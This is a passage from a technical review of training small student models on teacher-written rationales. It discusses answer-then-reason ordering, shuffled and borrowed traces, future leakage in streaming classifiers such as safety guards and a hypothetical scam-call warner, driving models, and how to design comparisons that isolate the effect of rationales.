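| Label, then the same 15 words shuffled | 71.2% |
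| Label, then 15 words similar to the label | 63.8% |

Wadhwa and colleagues got the best results for all three students on all three tests by putting the rationale after the label. This order beat labels alone by 4 to 16 points and the rationale-first order by 0.6 to 9 points. These gains are surprisingly large, given that Hsieh and colleagues gained only 1.1 points on the same everyday-knowledge questions by training a smaller student on labels and rationales as separate tasks. Wadhwa and colleagues don't report repeated training runs, and they left most training settings at their defaults, so a better-tuned baseline might have narrowed the gap.

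The result also eases the worry that a student would predict the rationale from the label alone. The student has to use the question to predict that the next sentence will be about bodybuilders being stronger than nerds, because the label "B" doesn't contain that information.

The comparison between the two orders doesn't reliably show whether a small model benefits from reasoning before it answers. Wadhwa and colleagues gave the teacher the correct answer, and all the sample rationales in their prompts begin with "The answer is" and the letter of the correct option. A student that copied this style would state its answer before giving any reasons, even in the rationale-first order. Rationales written without seeing the correct answer, which work towards one, might have done better when placed first.

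Shuffling the words of the rationale greatly reduced the accuracy of students that wrote it before the label. Gemma-2B scored only 20.5% on the physical comparisons, where guessing between the two options would have scored about 50%. Many of its outputs presumably contained no usable answer, because a student that first has to produce 36 words in random order can easily fail to give a label afterwards.

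When the label came first, shuffling the words of the reasoning lowered scores by no more than 3 points on any test. The student can't predict the order of shuffled words, however well it understands the question. For 36 different words, this adds about 2.7 to the average loss per word. But the student can still learn to predict from the question which words are likely to appear, and words such as "strength", "throw" and "faster" point to the same considerations in any order.

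Wadhwa and colleagues also masked words in the rationales at random. Students trained with the label first kept some of the benefit until more than 60% of the words were masked, and beyond that they did about as well as students trained on labels alone. With the rationale first, accuracy fell quickly once 40% of the words were masked, and at 60% it was worse than with no rationale. These students often wrote long strings of masks and ran out of space before reaching an answer.

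Wadhwa and colleagues looked for the words that mattered most using *integrated gradients*, which estimates how much each word of a rationale affects a model's answer. They kept the 15 highest-scoring words out of an average of 36. Training on these words helped the students about as much as training on the full rationales, whether or not the words were in order. On the physical comparisons, GPT-2 scored 59.1% with labels alone, 71.0% with full rationales and 71.3% with the key words. Words that people had picked as important raised its score to only 67.1%, perhaps because people picked fewer words.

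Words that merely resembled the correct answer barely helped the student. Wadhwa and colleagues chose them with Word2Vec, an older tool that places words with similar uses close together. These words depend on the label but not on the question, so a student can predict them without learning anything about the input. For the scam warner, "fraud", "criminal" and "deception" would probably help as little, while "branch", "staff" and "safe account" might be useful.

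Extra computation explained little of the gain from training on rationales. Wadhwa and colleagues had GPT-2 write a fixed number of meaningless placeholders before its answer, which improved its accuracy up to about 11 placeholders. Adding more didn't help and eventually lowered accuracy, and the improvement never matched that from rationales. In any case, these students also wrote the placeholders at inference, which a single-pass student can't do.

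Some direct evidence suggests that training on rationales improves a model's representations. Wadhwa and colleagues estimated which answer GPT-2 rated most likely at each of its 48 layers, using questions that all versions of the model got right. On 80% of these questions, the version trained with the rationale after the label gave the correct option a probability above 0.6 by layer 32. The rationale-first version reached that point by layer 39, and the label-only version by layer 44. The rationales seem to have helped the network produce a confident answer at an earlier layer, though that doesn't necessarily mean it answers correctly more often.

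Singh, Challagundla and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Distillation*, report a similar pattern for a 2-billion-parameter model that answers questions about film clips. They trained it on 900 examples with rationales of at most 20 tokens, again from a teacher that knew the answer. Accuracy was 36.3% with labels alone and 38.3% with the rationale after the label. A rationale before the label made the model worse, and random text after the label reduced accuracy to 28.0%, below the model's 30.3% without fine-tuning.

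However, the paper's numbers are strangely regular. It compares three methods of choosing training examples. Without rationales, every score for one method is halfway between the scores for the other two, apart from rounding. For two of the three methods, adding rationales improves nine of the ten scores on particular types of question by exactly 1.50 points. Separate measurements would hardly ever line up like this. The study shouldn't count for much until someone explains the figures or repeats the work.

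### Five ways to train a robot on reasoning

The most thorough comparison of the explanations comes from robotics. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) studies models that take a camera image and an instruction such as "put the carrot on the plate", and output the robot arm's next movements. Earlier work found that these models do better if they first write out a plan, the current subtask, the positions of the objects and gripper, and the direction to move. But writing all this takes so long that the robot can act only about once a second.

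They devised five recipes, called ECoT-Lite, that need less computation than full written reasoning, and compared them with full reasoning and a standard model on 90 simulated tasks. Each task had three versions: the standard one, one with the objects moved, and one with the objects moved and extra objects added. Each policy (a trained model that controls the robot) made 50 attempts at every version of every task, or 13,500 attempts. They tried three lengths of thinking tokens, which brought the total to nine policies and 121,500 attempts.

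| Recipe | How it works | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The model learns to output movements directly | 67.4% |
| Full reasoning | The model writes its reasoning before each movement, in training and in use | 76.6% |
| Reasoning dropout | The model trains like the one above, but some examples leave out the reasoning, and it writes none in use | 76.4% |
| Reasoning pre-training | The model learns to write reasoning, then trains on movements alone | 72.8% |
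| Reasoning scaffolding | The model reads the reasoning in some training examples but doesn't learn to write it | 70.3% |
| Reasoning co-training | Half of each training batch teaches reasoning and half teaches movements | 69.3% |
| Thinking tokens | The model gets 100, 200 or 300 empty tokens before each movement, in training and in use | 63.4% to 63.9% |

The standard errors are about 0.4 points, so chance variation between attempts can't explain most of these differences. The standard errors don't include variation between training runs.

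The results best support the explanation that training on reasoning improves the model's representations. Reasoning dropout and scaffolding differ only in whether the model has to learn to predict the reasoning, and learning to predict it added 6 points. Scaffolding, which resembles how Karki and colleagues trained their classifier of toxic messages, tested whether reasoning provides an easier learning path. It scored 3 points higher than the standard model, which weakly supports that idea. Adding empty tokens made the robot perform worse, so it didn't need extra computation.

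Co-training, which is similar to the separate tasks used by Hsieh and colleagues, gained only 2 points. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model learned reasoning and movement in largely separate parts of its network, so that the part that chose movements didn't benefit from the better representations. Pre-training avoids this because the whole network learns to reason before it learns to move. Chen and colleagues suggest that more reasoning data might force the two tasks to share more of the network, but they didn't test this.

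The two best recipes were then tested on a real robot arm with a larger model of 7 billion parameters. The tasks included unfamiliar objects and targets in unusual places. Over 444 trials, full reasoning succeeded 77.5% of the time, pre-training 69.4%, dropout 60.4% and the standard model 50.5%. Pre-training achieved about 70% of full reasoning's gain over the standard model, and dropout achieved little more than a third. The standard errors are 4 to 5 points, so the gap between full reasoning and dropout is probably real, but the smaller gap between full reasoning and pre-training could be chance.

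Full reasoning helped most when the robot met something new. When the target was higher up than usual, the robot succeeded in 58% of attempts with full reasoning, compared with 33% for pre-training, 25% for dropout and 8% for the standard model. When asked to reach for ketchup, a wrench or a mallet, it succeeded in 67% with full reasoning, compared with at most 22% for the others. In the examples that Chen and colleagues examined, writing down an unfamiliar object's position or the need to move upwards seemed to lead to the right movement. But when the task was to place one object to the left or right of another, pre-training and dropout succeeded every time, and full reasoning succeeded in only 75% of attempts. The robot made few attempts at each of these tasks.

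Chen and colleagues think dropout did so well in simulation because the 90 tasks were repetitive. The reasoning for a given task hardly varied, so the network could absorb it. The real tasks were more diverse. By analogy, a single-pass scam warner might absorb the reasoning for familiar scams but still need written steps for a new one.

The reported speed-up is about three times, but it compares different hardware. Full reasoning made 1 to 1.2 decisions per second on a data-centre processor with software tuned for speed, while the recipes that need less computation made more than 3.5 on a consumer graphics card. On the same consumer card, full reasoning made 0.3 to 0.5 decisions per second and the other recipes made 3 to 4, a speed-up of about 6 to 13 times.

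Unlike most rationales for a classifier, the robot's reasoning consisted in large part of facts about the scene. It included where things were as well as why a movement made sense, and in the simulated tasks the object and gripper positions came straight from the simulator. A rationale for a scam call that quotes the suspicious lines would be closer to this than one that describes the caller as manipulative.

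### Shuffled words and borrowed reasons

Students can learn from shuffled rationales, but the dual-head students of Xu and colleagues did badly with rationales from other examples, because only the shuffled rationales are still connected to the input. Shuffling the words of a rationale removes its grammar, but a scrambled rationale about branch staff still belongs to a call in which someone mentioned branch staff. A rationale from another call may be fluent, but it contains nothing about this one. In the notation used earlier, p(r | x) becomes p(r), so the student's best strategy for predicting the rationale r is to ignore the input x.

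Students that write their reasoning before answering behave differently from those that don't. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems in which a program can check every step. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models to write out the steps of a search algorithm and then give a path through a maze. The table compares their results with those of Wadhwa and colleagues.

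| Task | Student writes the text before answering | No text | Correct text | Shuffled text | Text from another example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge (Wadhwa and colleagues) | No | 63.1% | 70.9% | 69.6% | Not tested |
| Everyday knowledge (Wadhwa and colleagues) | Yes | 63.1% | 67.2% | 34.6% | Not tested |
| Word problems (Puduppully and colleagues) | Yes | 87.6% | 100.0% | 66.6% | 81.7% |
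| Mazes (Valmeekam and colleagues) | Yes | 10.0% | 79.9% | Not tested | 83.3% |

On the word problems, a student did better with a fluent trace from the wrong problem than with a scrambled trace from the right one. This makes sense if the student has to write the trace at inference, because it can learn to write a fluent but irrelevant trace and then answer, whereas writing a long scrambled one may disrupt its answer. A student that never writes the trace doesn't have this problem, so the trace's value depends on whether it contains information about the input.

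Puduppully and colleagues also found limits to how much an irrelevant trace can help a student. The 81.7% comes mostly from easy problems. On 15-step problems, the student with borrowed traces got 19.9% right, compared with 24.7% for the student with no traces and 98.8% for the one with correct traces. Always answering zero would have scored about 15%. Partial damage did much less harm. When they scrambled only the first 30% of each trace's sentences, the student still solved 74.9% of the 15-step problems. Scrambling the first 10% made almost no difference, even on problems longer than any in the training set.

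The maze results are harder to explain. Training on borrowed traces worked as well as training on correct ones and far better than training on none. In a second experiment with a different type of maze, models trained on borrowed traces found correct paths 89.1% of the time, compared with 56.2% for models trained on correct traces. When Valmeekam and colleagues replaced only some of the correct traces with borrowed ones, accuracy fell when the borrowed share was small and recovered as it rose towards 100%. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness in traces.

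Extra computation may be part of the reason. A search through a maze can take thousands of tokens, and the model makes another pass with the whole maze in view for each one. It might use those passes to work out the path, regardless of what the tokens contain. The traces for the word problems are much shorter, which could be why borrowed ones didn't help there. Neither study tested this idea, but if it is right, we can learn little from the maze result about a student that writes no trace, since it never makes the extra passes.

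*Position* (2025), which argues against treating such traces as thoughts, reports that Llama and Qwen models fine-tuned to answer questions likewise learned better from incorrect traces than from correct ones. It also cites Dualformer, a model that improved at solving mazes after training on search traces with missing steps. These papers share several authors, and in all their experiments the student models write traces when run after training. The results are good evidence that a trace can help the model that writes it without being a valid argument. They don't show that a classifier can learn from irrelevant rationales, and the experiment by Xu and colleagues suggests that it can't.

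### Whether reasons written to fit the answer still teach

The evidence so far suggests that label-conditioned rationales, which the teacher writes after being given the answer, may do little harm to a student that never writes out its reasoning and more harm to one that has to. If the student only needs to learn which details of a call matter, it may make no difference whether the teacher picked them out before or after it was given the answer. A student that writes out its reasoning has to get from the evidence to the answer without being given the answer, and a rationale that started from the answer may not show how to do that.

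Wadhwa and colleagues took all their rationales from a teacher that knew the answer, and the rationales still helped every student that wrote the label first. Such rationales also helped the dual-head students of Xu and colleagues, and Tian and colleagues got better results when their teachers had seen the answers. But showing the teacher the answer lowered students' scores on the mathematics test where they had to write out the derivation.

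*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) suggests why students that write their reasoning may be more exposed. It describes a model trained on a teacher's reasoning to answer medical questions, and measures the probability the model gave its eventual answer at each step. Before any reasoning was written, this probability averaged 0.75 in the original model and 0.64 in the trained one. Its lowest point across the steps fell from 0.69 to 0.49. The trained model was therefore less committed to an answer in advance, so its written reasoning had more chance to change the outcome, for better or worse.

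Other results count against the hypothesis. The rationales of Wadhwa and colleagues also helped when students wrote them before the label, by 1.5 to 9.5 points over labels alone, so reproducing a label-conditioned rationale is not always harmful. The effect may depend on the type of task. A maths problem needs a chain of steps in the right order, while a question about who can throw a baseball faster needs one relevant fact. The maze experiments also count against the hypothesis, because those students benefited from writing traces that couldn't have produced the answer.

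The favourable evidence is also incomplete. Neither Wadhwa and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues compared label-conditioned rationales with blind ones, and Tian and colleagues used teacher models too weak to settle the question. A proper test would use one teacher and one set of examples to train four students, one for each combination of rationale type (blind or label-conditioned) and position (before or after the label). It should include both a task that needs a derivation and one that doesn't.

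No one has run that test yet, but a single-pass scam warner can probably learn from label-conditioned rationales if they are specific to the call. The greater danger is a rationale that would fit any scam, such as "The caller uses typical fraud tactics". Engineers can check for this by shuffling the rationales for ten scam calls and asking another language model to match them to the transcripts. They should first remove names and amounts, which would give the match away. If the model's accuracy is little better than the 10% expected from guessing, the rationales are interchangeable, and training on them is unlikely to beat training on the labels.

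## Fitting the supervision to a stream

A teacher usually labels a recording after processing all of it, but a streaming student has to decide partway through. If engineers train the student on a prefix with the label or rationale for the whole recording, the target may depend on something said later. This problem is called *future leakage*, and reweighting the loss doesn't remove it because the fault is in the targets.

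Training on labels usually causes false alarms early in the call. Suppose a training set contains 500 scam calls and 500 genuine ones, all beginning "This is the security team at your bank." If every prefix of a scam call is labelled "scam", the student does best by scoring that opening 0.5. If only one in ten calls with this opening is a scam in real life, that score is far too high, and a warning threshold of 0.4 would interrupt every genuine call that begins this way. A small training set makes this worse, because the student can memorise accidental details of the openings, such as a name that occurs only in the scam recordings.

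With rationales, leakage trains the student to predict reasons that have no basis in the input so far. After the call's opening sentence, it would have to predict text about branch staff and a safe account. Neither is in the prefix, so the student can only learn which accusations tend to follow the name of a bank. A reason-then-answer student would then generate evidence that isn't in the input. A student that writes no rationale in use wouldn't show the customer such evidence. But training would still have pushed its network to represent a familiar scam story as soon as a caller mentions a bank, and its decision depends on the same network.

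### The scam call in six sentences

The table shows a shortened version of the invented scam call, with invented probabilities. The call's fourth sentence is decisive, because a real bank has no reason to keep a customer away from its own branch.

| The prefix ends with | Final label copied back | Label that changes when the evidence suffices | Probability that the call is a scam | Points of the full-call rationale with support so far |
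|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "This is the security team at your bank." | Scam | Not yet | 0.10 | None |
| 2. "We have noticed a suspicious payment." | Scam | Not yet | 0.15 | He reports a suspicious payment, as real banks do |
| 3. "Please stay on the line." | Scam | Not yet | 0.30 | No change |
| 4. "Do not mention this to staff at your branch." | Scam | Scam | 0.95 | He also keeps her away from her branch |
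| 5. "I have opened a safe account for you." | Scam | Scam | 0.98 | No change |
| 6. "Please move your savings into it now." | Scam | Scam | 1.00 | He also wants her savings in an account she does not control |

Copying the final label back takes no extra work. Scam calls and genuine calls with the same opening get opposite labels, so over enough calls the student learns something close to the probabilities in the fourth column. This works only if the share of scams in the training set is realistic or the engineers correct for it. To correct a score, they multiply its odds by the real odds of a scam and divide by the odds in the training set. In the example above, the odds go from 1:1 to 1:9, and the score falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

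A student can learn when to act from a label that changes partway through the call, but someone has to find the sentence where it should change. Such a label also means something different from similar labels in content moderation. A chatbot's response is harmless until the harmful passage appears, but a scam call is a scam from the first word, even when there is no evidence yet. The customer's phone therefore shouldn't show "not yet" as "this call is safe".

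Unlike the changing label, a probability preserves the difference between the first sentence and the third. It also lets the engineers choose the warning threshold after training. However, the probability is hard to estimate because each recording shows only one way the call could have continued.

The rationale needs the same treatment as the label. A language model can match each point in the full-call rationale to the sentence that first supports it, then delete the points whose sentence hasn't arrived. This takes little compute, but the remaining wording may still reveal how the call ends, for example by calling the suspicious payment "a pretext". It is safer to have the teacher write a new rationale from the prefix alone, as Pan and colleagues did for each second of their simulated dialogues.

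Showing the teacher the final label along with the prefix brings the leakage back. Label-conditioned rationales may do little harm when the student sees the complete text, because the evidence is somewhere in its input. But an early prefix may contain no evidence for the label, in which case the teacher can only invent reasons.

### Finding the decisive moment

For HiThink Turn, their voice assistant module, Chen and colleagues labelled the shortest prefix that shows the user wants a response. If the phrases of a transcript are y₁, y₂ and so on, that prefix ends at phrase

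k = min { k : f(y₁ … yₖ) = response },

where f is a language model's judgement. Software that aligns the transcript with the audio then gives the time at which phrase k ends.

An experiment measured the benefit by keeping the trained model's predictions fixed and changing only which predictions made the assistant stop talking. When it stopped only for complete requests, it responded to 89% of interruptions, taking 3.38 seconds on average in the successful cases. When it also stopped for the shortest sufficient prefixes, it responded to 98%, and the average fell to 1.32 seconds.

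The module's 240 ms chunks of audio often end in the middle of a word. Chen and colleagues therefore cut training recordings at random chunk boundaries and kept in the transcript only the words that had finished by then. They labelled these pieces "incomplete", unless a language model found that the user's wish for a response was already clear. Without this data, the assistant took its turn in 84% of the cases where it should have, compared with 96% with it. It also reacted slightly faster without the data, mainly because it decided too early when a boundary split a word.

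Placing the label at the earliest positive judgement means that a single false positive from the labelling model can put it too early. If the model wrongly finds enough evidence in 5% of prefixes and its errors are independent, the scam call has a 14% chance (1 − 0.95³) of getting the label "scam" before the fourth sentence.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a stricter procedure for Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard model that checks a chatbot's response token by token. Several language models continue the response from each token, and another guard model judges the completed versions. If at least 85% are unsafe or controversial, a model with 235 billion parameters reads only the response up to that token and judges whether it is already unsafe. The boundary is the first token that fails both tests. Every token before it gets the label "safe", and the rest get the label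 of the whole response. Without the second test, the boundary would come too early, because language models can turn a harmless beginning into a harmful response.

Qwen3Guard-Stream makes its decisions with small output layers on top of a language model. At each token of the response, the network's last layer produces a list of numbers h, from which the guard computes

x = LayerNorm(W₁h), risk = softmax(W₂x), category = softmax(W₃x).

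LayerNorm rescales the numbers, softmax turns them into probabilities, and training sets the weights W. The risk label is safe, controversial or unsafe, and the category is a type of harm, such as violence. A separate set of layers classifies the user's question. The training loss averages the errors over all the tokens in the response, but counts category errors only where the correct risk label isn't "safe". In use, the guard flags a response after two risky tokens in a row, so a single stray prediction doesn't stop the chatbot.

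This design greatly reduces the number of tokens the guard has to read. The Qwen Team compared it with a guard that starts again from the beginning after every 32 tokens. On a 1,024-token response, such a guard reads 16,896 tokens, while the streaming guard reads each token once. The streaming guard is about two points less accurate than guards that judge the complete text. In 813 responses where people had marked the earliest unsafe or controversial sentence, the guard's first flag fell within that sentence nearly 86% of the time. Reasoning traces were harder. In a set of 569 responses that included them, the guard detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of cases.

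*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead checks the response at the end of each sentence. A comma also counts as the end of a sentence, so the sentences are often only clauses and average about 10 tokens. The training set, StreamSafe, contains about 8,900 full conversations and 52,600 prefixes, with the first unsafe sentence marked.

The prefixes cluster around the first unsafe sentence. For the scam call, the sampling rule would produce four training examples. The prefixes ending at sentence 3 and at either sentence 1 or 2 would be labeled "safe", and those ending at sentences 4 and 6 would be labeled "unsafe". In longer responses, the rule takes up to three consecutive prefixes, the first ending at the first unsafe sentence, plus the full text. From a safe response, it takes one early prefix and the full text. The last safe prefix and the first unsafe one are especially useful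 because they differ by one sentence, so the student has to learn what in that sentence mattered.

SentGuard's training has two stages. The 4-billion-parameter student first learns to judge full conversations, then trains on full conversations and prefixes together with the loss

L = L_full + 4 · L_prefix.

In both training and use, the student writes its answer (safe, uncertain or unsafe) and then structured evidence: what the chatbot is doing, how high the risk is, and which categories of harm apply. The system can act on the answer without waiting for the evidence. Yu, Wang and colleagues varied the prefixes and the base model but always kept the evidence, so their results don't show whether learning to write it improved the answers.

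The system also holds each sentence in a display buffer until it passes SentGuard's check. SentGuard checks the text up to the end of that sentence while the chatbot writes the next one. A check takes 36 ms on average, so pausing the chatbot for every check would add 576 ms to a 16-sentence response. The buffer adds only 36 ms at speeds up to 160 tokens per second, because only the last check happens after the chatbot finishes writing. A scam warner can't hold back a caller's words without disrupting the conversation, so the customer hears the fourth sentence as soon as the student does.

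### Forecasting the rest of the stream

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, avoid looking for a boundary. Their guard model, StreamGuard, predicts how harmful a response is likely to be once it is complete. To make a target for a prefix, they sampled M continuations, had another guard model score each completed response between 0 and 1, and took the average:

v = (1/M) × [score(prefix + continuation 1) + … + score(prefix + continuation M)].

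Four language models each wrote four continuations, for a total of M = 16. The complete response kept its ordinary label. StreamGuard produces its forecast from a single output layer, without generating text.

Kavumba and colleagues argue that copying the final label back to earlier prefixes wrongly marks openings such as "I" or "The" as unsafe. They attribute this approach to Constitutional Classifiers, an earlier system for screening chatbot output. But a copied label is also a forecast, based on the one continuation that followed. Over many examples, copied labels give the right average for the training set, but with far more noise than averages of sampled continuations. If a prefix has an even chance of ending badly, the typical error is 0.5 for a single copied label and 0.125 for the average of 16 independent continuations. Sampling should therefore help most when there are few recordings.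 The experiments don't include a StreamGuard trained on copied labels, so they don't measure how much sampling helps.

They do include a fairly close comparison with boundary labels, using two guards built on 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. A flag counts as on time if it comes by the end of the first unsafe sentence.

| Guard | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms on safe responses that resemble unsafe ones |
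|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream (strict setting) | 88.3% | 2.1% | 9.6% | 7.1% |
| StreamGuard | 92.3% | 3.0% | 4.7% | 7.2% |

StreamGuard missed half as many unsafe responses with almost the same rate of false alarms. But the two guards trained on different examples, so the targets may not account for the whole difference. StreamGuard also depends on the older project, since a larger Qwen3Guard model scored its continuations.

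The forecast depends heavily on which model writes the continuations. An 8-billion-parameter version of StreamGuard was on time for 92.6% of responses when the mixture of four models wrote them, 93.8% when a small Llama model wrote them alone, and 85.9% when a small Qwen model did. Using the highest score instead of the average raised the on-time rate to 95.1%, but raised false alarms from 4.5% to 6.8%.

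For the scam warner, a language model would have to continue a phone call from its first sentence. It might turn too many calls into scams, because a scam makes a more interesting story than a routine call from a bank. Engineers could check this by comparing the share of scams among its continuations with the share among recorded calls that begin the same way. Generating the continuations would also take a lot of compute, since 16 at each of six prefixes would mean 480,000 endings for 5,000 calls. Kavumba and colleagues lost little accuracy when they made targets for only every fourth or eighth token in much of a response.

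### Measuring how early the warnings come

Yu, Wang and colleagues use three measures that show when a student gives its warning, which ordinary accuracy on complete recordings doesn't. Let f be the number of the sentence at which the guard first flags a response.

- *Detection@k* is the share of unsafe responses with f ≤ k.
- The *mean first detection sentence* is the average of f over the unsafe responses that the guard flags at all.
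- The *streaming false-positive rate* is the share of safe responses that the guard flags at any point.

Suppose a student warns at sentence 4 of one scam call, at sentence 6 of another, and never during a third. Its Detection@4 is 33%, its Detection@6 is 67%, and its mean first detection sentence is 5. The mean excludes missed calls, so a student that catches only the most obvious scams can look fast.

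On average over five test sets, SentGuard detected 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences, with the first detection at sentence 1.72 and a streaming false-positive rate of 7.41%. The false-positive rate ranged from 4.5% on WildGuardTest to 15.2% on Safe-RLHF. On WildGuardTest, SentGuard detected 88.7% of unsafe responses within two sentences. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream detected 52.8% with a similar false-positive rate (4.0%), so SentGuard wasn't faster there just because it flagged both safe and unsafe responses more often.

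Training on prefixes seems to have made a large difference. When Yu, Wang and colleagues trained the student on full conversations alone, it detected only 61.3% of the unsafe WildGuardTest responses within two sentences. They don't give false-positive rates for this comparison, so some of the gain could come from the student flagging responses more readily. Model size hardly mattered on StreamSafe, where base models with 3 to 30 billion parameters all detected just under 90% of unsafe responses within two sentences, which is encouraging for small students.

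Repeated checks make it hard to keep the false-positive rate low. If a guard wrongly flags a safe prefix 0.5% of the time and its errors are independent, it flags 7.7% of safe responses over 16 checks. A scam warner that updates every 2 seconds makes 300 checks in a ten-minute call, and at the same error rate it would give a false warning in 78% of genuine calls. Real errors cluster, so the true figure would be lower, but engineers should still measure false alarms per call or per hour.

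These measures also reward some warnings that come too early. A student that flagged a scam as soon as the bank was named would get credit for a detection at sentence 1, although it had no evidence. The on-time rate used by Kavumba and colleagues has the same flaw, since any flag before the unsafe sentence counts as on time. For scam calls, engineers should mark the decisive sentence in each test recording and separately count the warnings before, at and after it.

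Existing test sets contain few cases like the six-sentence call. In 91% of the responses that Kavumba and colleagues used to measure timing, the first unsafe sentence is the first sentence of the response. Good results on these test sets are therefore a poor guide to how a student behaves when the evidence builds up slowly.

### Which systems learn from reasons

HiThink Turn and the three guards show how to make targets for prefixes, but none of them trains on free-text reasons.

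| System | What it trains on | What it writes in use |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | Risk and category labels | Nothing beyond its decisions |
| StreamGuard | Estimated probabilities and final labels | Nothing beyond a score |
| HiThink Turn | Labels for the state of the conversation, and transcripts | A label and a transcript, without reasons |
| SentGuard | Labels and structured evidence | The label, then the evidence |

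*StreamingThinker* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2025) does use free-text reasoning, but its students also write that reasoning after training. A teacher wrote a short piece of reasoning for each sentence of a problem, in order. The researchers checked that there was one piece per sentence and that each resembled its sentence in meaning. During training, a mask stopped the student from reading later sentences while it learned to write each piece. The teacher's text can still hint at later sentences, because the mask doesn't filter that text and a piece that hints at a later sentence can still resemble its own.

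Their students reason while the input is arriving, which reduced the wait for an answer by more than 60% when tested on input arriving at the speed of speech. At 150 words per minute, a 15-word sentence takes 6 seconds, enough time to generate 300 tokens at 20 ms each. A student that writes its reasoning might keep up with a phone call if it writes once per sentence, though it would still need far more compute than one that outputs only a score.

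### Driving models that learn from a teacher's reasons

Examples of free-text reasons used only in training are easier to find in driving than in speech or moderation. A driving model replans the car's path as camera images arrive, usually on a computer too small to run a large language model. *AutoE2E* (2026), which describes a driving model with no language component, notes that developers of planners that reason in words almost always handle this limit by distillation. The robot policies in ECoT-Lite are a closely related case.

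*VLM-AD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4o as the teacher. GPT-4o receives an image from the car's front camera and describes what the car is doing, what it will do next, and why. The driving model learns to predict these descriptions as vectors, much as in the earlier vector objective. It also learns to classify the car's actions, such as "turn left". The car doesn't need GPT-4o while driving. The researchers report that adding this training to existing driving models makes planned paths more accurate and reduces collisions.

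The teacher's image also contains a red line showing where the car went next. The prompt instructs the teacher to explain the driving from the scene without referring to the line, but the line still reveals the outcome. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van a second after the image was taken, and the driver brakes. The child isn't in the image, so the teacher has to give some other reason for braking, perhaps the van itself. The driving model would then learn to associate parked vans with braking. This is future leakage combined with post-hoc rationalisation, and the instruction not to mention the line only makes it harder to spot.

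A driving model normally trains on the path the driver took next, because it is meant to predict that path. But a text is a problem when it presents something from the future as a reason visible now.

*VERDI* (Feng, Mei and colleagues, 2025) uses three texts for each moment. The first describes the road and nearby objects from past and current images. The other two explain what other road users and the car itself do next, and to write them the teacher also sees a later image and the car's true future path. The driving model learns to match each text's vector at the corresponding stage of its own processing. Its planned paths were up to 11% closer to the real ones than those of models without this training, and its rate of avoiding collisions in a simulator was 10% better than its base model's. These results don't separate the effect of the first text from that of the other two, which leak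 information about the future.

*DiMA*, presented in *Distilling Multi-modal Large Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, trains a language model and a planner together on a shared view of the scene, then drives without the language model. The planner learns mostly from the language model's internal features, so DiMA is weaker evidence about training on written reasons.

*DRIFT* (Aghajanzadeh, Wong and colleagues, 2026) avoids the leakage in the last stage of training. In its driving system, a language model with 135 million parameters comments on what the car should do and why. A small module learns to predict, from the scene alone, 16 vectors that summarise the language model's internal state as it writes the comment. The planner uses these predicted vectors, so the car can drive with the language model switched off. Early in training, the comments come from the annotated recordings.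 In the last stage, the language model writes them itself from the current scene, so the targets don't depend on what the expert driver did later.

| Training | Language model in use | Driving score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No language | None | 95.45 |
| Short early stage with questions about the scene | Off | 95.94 |
| The same, plus a long stage with comments | Off | 95.97 |
| The same, plus a long stage with comments | On for every frame | 96.06 |
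| The same, plus a long stage with comments | On for every second frame | 97.03 |

With the language model off, training on language raised the score by about half a point, which is within the variation between test runs. Almost all of that gain came from the short early stage, which mainly taught the system to answer questions about the scene. After that stage, collisions with pedestrians fell from seven to two. The long stage with comments made almost no difference unless the language model was running, and even then the researchers had picked the best setting on the same test. Running the language model on every frame raised the time per decision from 35 to 172 ms.

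The result fits the robot experiments, in which much of the useful "reasoning" consisted of facts about the scene. For a scam warner, the equivalent facts would be answers to questions such as "Has the caller asked for money?" and "Has he told her not to talk to anyone?" These answers depend only on what the caller has said so far, and a teacher can identify the sentence where each one changes. They would make good first training targets, before the engineers pay to generate a free-text rationale at every prefix.

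## Testing whether the reasoning helped

If a student trained on rationales beats an ordinary classifier by a point, the rationales are only one possible cause. The student may have started from a better base model, trained for longer, or had a lucky random seed. To isolate the effect of the rationales, engineers need to train several versions of the student that are as similar as possible apart from the rationales.

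### Comparisons that isolate the rationales

The most important comparison is with a label-only baseline that has the same base model, examples and budget, including the same number of tuning attempts. Suppose scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, and the engineers try five weights for the rationale loss but train the baseline only once. If they keep the run with the best test score, it will beat the baseline by about half a point on average even if the rationales have no effect. They should choose the weight on separate validation data and give the baseline five attempts too. It's also worth training a baseline on the extra labelled calls that the money spent on rationales could have bought.

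To check whether the content of the rationales matters, engineers can swap them between examples, as Xu and colleagues did. Swapping only between calls with the same label keeps each rationale consistent with the label. Swapped rationales can be worse than none, so to show a benefit, a student trained on the original rationales has to beat both the student trained on swapped ones and the label-only baseline.

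A reason-then-answer student trained on the same rationales gives an idea of how much written reasoning can add. Its score isn't a strict upper limit, because such a student can score below a label-only classifier if it is poorly trained.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Correct rationales beat labels alone, and swapped ones don't | Reasons specific to each example helped |
| Correct and swapped rationales beat labels alone by the same amount | The extra text helped, whatever it said about the example |
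| Correct rationales beat swapped ones but not labels alone | Swapped rationales do harm, and correct ones add nothing |
| Only the reason-then-answer student beats labels alone | The task needs written steps, or the student failed to absorb them |
| All versions score about the same | The rationales add nothing, or the test is too easy to show it |

Small gains need many training runs. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of s points and the true gain is d points, the number of runs of each version needed to detect it about 80% of the time is roughly

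n = 16 × (s/d)².

With s = 0.4, detecting a half-point gain takes about 10 runs of each version, and detecting a 0.2-point gain takes 64. The formula gives three runs for a full-point gain, but four or five would be safer because three give a very rough estimate of s.

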